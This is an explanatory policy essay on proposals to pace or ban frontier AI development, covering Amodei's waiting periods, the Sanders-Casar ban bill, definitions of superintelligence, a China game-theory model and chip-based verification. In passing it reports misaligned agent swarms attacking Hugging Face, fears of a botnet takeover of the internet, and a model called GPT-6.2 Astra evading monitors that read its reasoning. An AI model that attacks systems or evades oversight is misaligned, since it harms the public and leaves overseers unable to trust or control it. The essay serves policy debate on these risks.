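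The index measures how well models do on tests, not whether they are safe, whether anyone could stop them, or how well hospitals and banks would cope with them. A 3-point gain might bring slightly better essays or the ability to break into a power grid, so the size of a gain doesn't show how much danger it adds. The example therefore compares the speed of lawmaking with the speed of AI progress, but it can't show how much risk a delay removes.

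Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Legislators can partly make up for this slowness by writing laws that apply to any model with a given ability, instead of laws about today's models. The rule then already exists when a model acquires the ability.

### Proposals to slow down

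Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models without stopping it. The idea gained wide support in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

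The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, agreed on little beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

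In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They are uncertain about much of this but still favour preparing the option, as long as the preparations would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

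Amodei went further in September, giving two reasons for slowing down now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

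He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known how to use the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he suggests for the extra time: better monitoring and isolation of models, alignment research, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), and more reliable tests.

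His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

On 30 November Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would apply only to frontier companies and rest on five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains one by one:

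- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and not only when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
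- For an initial 60 to 90 days, a much more capable model could not help build the next frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

This is much stronger than the bill Anthropic circulated in October, under which a judge could stop a model only over an imminent risk. It would also cover models that a company never intends to release, such as the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

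### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The comparison makes sense if each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose the first new model takes six months to build, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The second then takes three months, the third six weeks, and the sixth less than six days. The whole series would take less than a year, however many models it included.

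If the company had to wait 75 days before using each model to help develop the next, the sixth would take up to 81 days instead of about 6. The actual time would be somewhere in between, because the company would keep working with older models during the wait. But people would probably have weeks instead of days to study each model. A wait helps far more in a runaway like this than at today's steady pace, where it gains 3 points.

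Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude will be enough to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two", and only the longer wait comes close to that, provided each wait delays progress by its full length.

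The rule also has gaps that a company could exploit. It applies to a "much more capable" model, so a developer might release its improvements in steps too small to qualify. The exemption for safety work is sensible, but safety research and capability research overlap. A model that finds bugs in training code for safety reasons also improves the next training run. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly thinks any company could game the risk assessments if it wanted to.

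Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan depends entirely on the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. A power to block training deserves this scrutiny even more than a power to block releases, because the public wouldn't notice a missing training run as it would a missing product. The deadlines, written reasons and court review that would restrain a power over releases should also apply to training, and the evaluators inside the companies could report publicly when a regulator has stepped in or failed to.

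### Who has slowed down

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the September essay. But Altman endorsed only pacing and outside evaluators, and Musk wrote only "Dario is right," according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The two governments that matter most, the US and China, rejected the proposal. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. But the accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and its checks concern how companies supervise their models, not how fast they develop them.

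Anthropic has since done the most to slow itself down deliberately. It adopted the 14-day wait, postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Diario TI adds that another 100-plus employees will move to safety and security work, and that the company found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not lasting commitments. OpenAI's pauses lasted longer than some of these measures, but they followed security failures.

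Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. One company's restraint is therefore of limited use, as Amodei says. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The same arithmetic applies between countries. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every 75-day wait delayed American developers by the full 75 days and Chinese developers never waited, three to five waits would use up that lead. Mowshowitz thinks the real lead is larger, because catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. He is probably right that Chinese progress would slow if there were fewer American advances to copy. Still, national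 pacing can last only a few generations of models unless chip restrictions lengthen the lead or China slows down too.

### What the bans would forbid

A ban goes further than slowing development, and it requires a definition of what is banned. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress but noted that several employees of AI companies had endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

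Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence within three weeks. The summary they published first, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The later version, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

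The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor" characteristic. According to Reason, a precursor characteristic is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term once without defining it. Amodei does define *full* recursive self-improvement, as a model building its successor with no human involvement.

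Anthony Aguirre would instead use a numerical limit to define what is banned. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), he asks for definitions of forbidden development to be "as crisp as possible". Computing power suits such a definition because inspectors can count it. His institute's limit of 10²⁷ calculations during training would apply to systems that are strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

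Claude is a good test of these definitions because so much is known about how Anthropic uses it.

| What the text forbids | Does it cover today's Claude? |
|---|---|
| AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks (first summary) | Probably, if "people" means typical adults |
| AI that exceeds people across most domains (later version) | Arguably for typical adults, but not for leading experts |
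| AI able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research (precursor) | Almost certainly |
| AI that builds its successor with no human involvement (Amodei) | No |
| AI strong in all three respects and above the computing limit (Aguirre) | Depends on how much computing power its training took |

The first two rows depend on which humans the law has in mind, and neither text specifies this.

Reason objects that the precursor clause would outlaw AI that is already in use, and the sponsors' press release supports this by describing today's models as able to automate research. The sponsors could answer that they want to stop development at about this point. But a ban on possession would affect far more than development. A hospital running a capable open-weight model on its own computers could be breaking the law, although it has no interest in building better AI. The clause would be easier to defend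 if it applied only to developers and only above a measured level of automation.

Amodei's definition, by contrast, is too narrow. A company could avoid it by having one employee approve each step, even if that employee understood none of them. A workable ban on self-improvement would need to specify how much people must understand and decide.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has also proposed a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills in both countries to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. This may soon make the vocabulary more confusing, and lawmakers who wanted to ban superintelligence would then have to make clear that they didn't mean all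 AI.

### The argument for a ban

Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues for an international ban in Persuasion. His case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.
2. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, wherever someone built it.
3. Governments can define what they forbid and check whether others comply.
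4. So they should jointly forbid it.

Amodei rejects the first premise. He believes that people can build AI safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

A better objection is that people learn to control a technology by working with it, so a ban might prevent the research that would make superintelligence safe. That was a good argument in 2023, but it is weaker now because Amodei himself describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine" for such research. Scientists could study them for years without building anything stronger. They might still not learn how a far more intelligent system behaves, but building one to find out would be dangerous.

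A reply to Miotti, also in Persuasion, denies that there is any such threshold to fear. It argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that almost all processes of improvement eventually level off. Both points may be true, and the first is a problem for a law that refers to "human cognitive performance". But a regulator doesn't need a scale of intelligence to test whether a model can break into a well-protected network, and improvement could level off far above human ability. The reply also claims that anyone can follow a chatbot's deliberations by reading the reasoning it displays, but GPT-6.2 Astra's improved ability to evade monitors that read its reasoning is evidence against relying on that.

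**Competition with China.** Many people who accept the danger still oppose a ban because they expect an authoritarian state to build superintelligence if democracies don't. How strong this objection is depends on whether the builder can control a superintelligence. Coming second could be terrible if so, but if nobody can control it, the winner gains nothing.

Suppose a government values building a controlled superintelligence first at +10, a rival doing so at −20, and losing control at −100, no matter who built it. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the builder would keep control. If both countries build, each has an even chance of being first. The government can then expect:

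| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Government refrains | 0 | −60 |
| Government builds | −45 | −52.5 |

A government does much better by refraining if its rival refrains, and slightly better by building if its rival builds. The two companies deciding whether to skip a safeguard faced a different choice, because each did better by skipping it whatever the other did. Two governments that trust each other to refrain have no reason to cheat unless one is more than about 91% sure of keeping control. Some leaders may be that confident, and a treaty would have to deter them with sanctions. For the others, the objection about China is about verification, because each side needs to know what the other is doing.

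### Checking that other countries comply

Miotti thinks verification is possible because building advanced AI is a large industrial process. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

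A satellite can find a data centre but can't tell whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Aguirre would therefore build checks into the chips themselves, similar to the features that make a stolen phone useless to a thief:

- A chip could establish its location and shut down if someone moves it to a forbidden place.
- It could connect only to chips on an approved list, which limits how large a cluster anyone can assemble.
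- It could need a fresh licence after a certain number of calculations, so that withholding the licence would stop the model.

A violation of the 10²⁷ limit would be very difficult to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that, so reaching 10²⁷ calculations within a year would take about 80,000 chips and over 100 megawatts of power. But if better methods cut the computing power needed for the same ability to a third each year, that ability would take about 3,000 chips after three years and 1,000 after four, and a cluster that size could fit into an ordinary warehouse.

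So a fixed limit would gradually become less effective, and inspectors would have to keep lowering it, which would affect more and more harmless work. Miotti concedes that monitoring might become impossible within a few years, and takes this as a reason to hurry. Collingridge's dilemma supports his view, since governments can restrict a few chip factories and large data centres much more easily than thousands of small ones. But if monitoring does become impossible, a ban based on hardware may only delay more powerful systems.

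The chip features have weaknesses too. Most chips already in use lack them, and a state that has the chips in its own laboratories can take its time trying to disable the features. Inspectors would need to visit data centres, as nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants. Miotti points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but nine countries now have such weapons, and North Korea built its own after leaving the treaty meant to prevent that. A similar record might be good enough for a weapon that its owner can choose not to use, but it would be much less reassuring for a system that is dangerous as soon as one country builds it.

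### What a ban would cost

The reply to Miotti argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by designing vaccines quickly in a pandemic. Amodei has a personal reason to take this seriously, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Defenders of a ban can answer that existing AI may already help develop vaccines. This answer works well for a narrow ban on superintelligence but not for the precursor clause, which could also take away the models now helping researchers.

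Suppose a safe superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a one-year delay would be justified if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.12 percentage points. During a 50-year ban, 500 million people would die who could have been saved, so the ban would have to reduce that chance by about 6 points. This calculation leaves out future generations, whose existence also depends on avoiding extinction, and assumes that the benefits would arrive at once. A short delay is still much easier to justify than a permanent ban, provided that people use the time to make AI safer, since otherwise lives would be lost without reducing the danger.

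This is a good argument for a ban that ends when developers can show they can control what they want to build. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, but Casar also describes the aim as banning "AI too powerful for humans to control" in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei says he would stop if he thought safe AI was impossible, and his capability thresholds would block a model whose safety had not kept up. If regulators set those thresholds strictly and no developer could meet them, pacing would amount to a ban.

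The two sides still disagree about who has to prove what. Casar's bill would keep superintelligence illegal however strong the evidence that it is safe. Amodei's plan depends heavily on how much evidence a regulator demands, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. The developer of a system that might kill everyone should have to show that it is controllable before training begins, because a test afterwards may come too late. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition to a pause is about China and how much is about the benefits of AI.

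Governments can start building the means of verification before they decide whether to pause AI development or set a strict speed limit on it. Either policy would need chips that inspectors can trace and people trained to inspect data centres, and these take years to put in place. If the danger turns out to be small, governments can leave the tools unused. Chip licences need more care, because whoever issues them could switch off another country's AI. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone withholds a licence would make that power harder to abuse, but also slower to use in an emergency.
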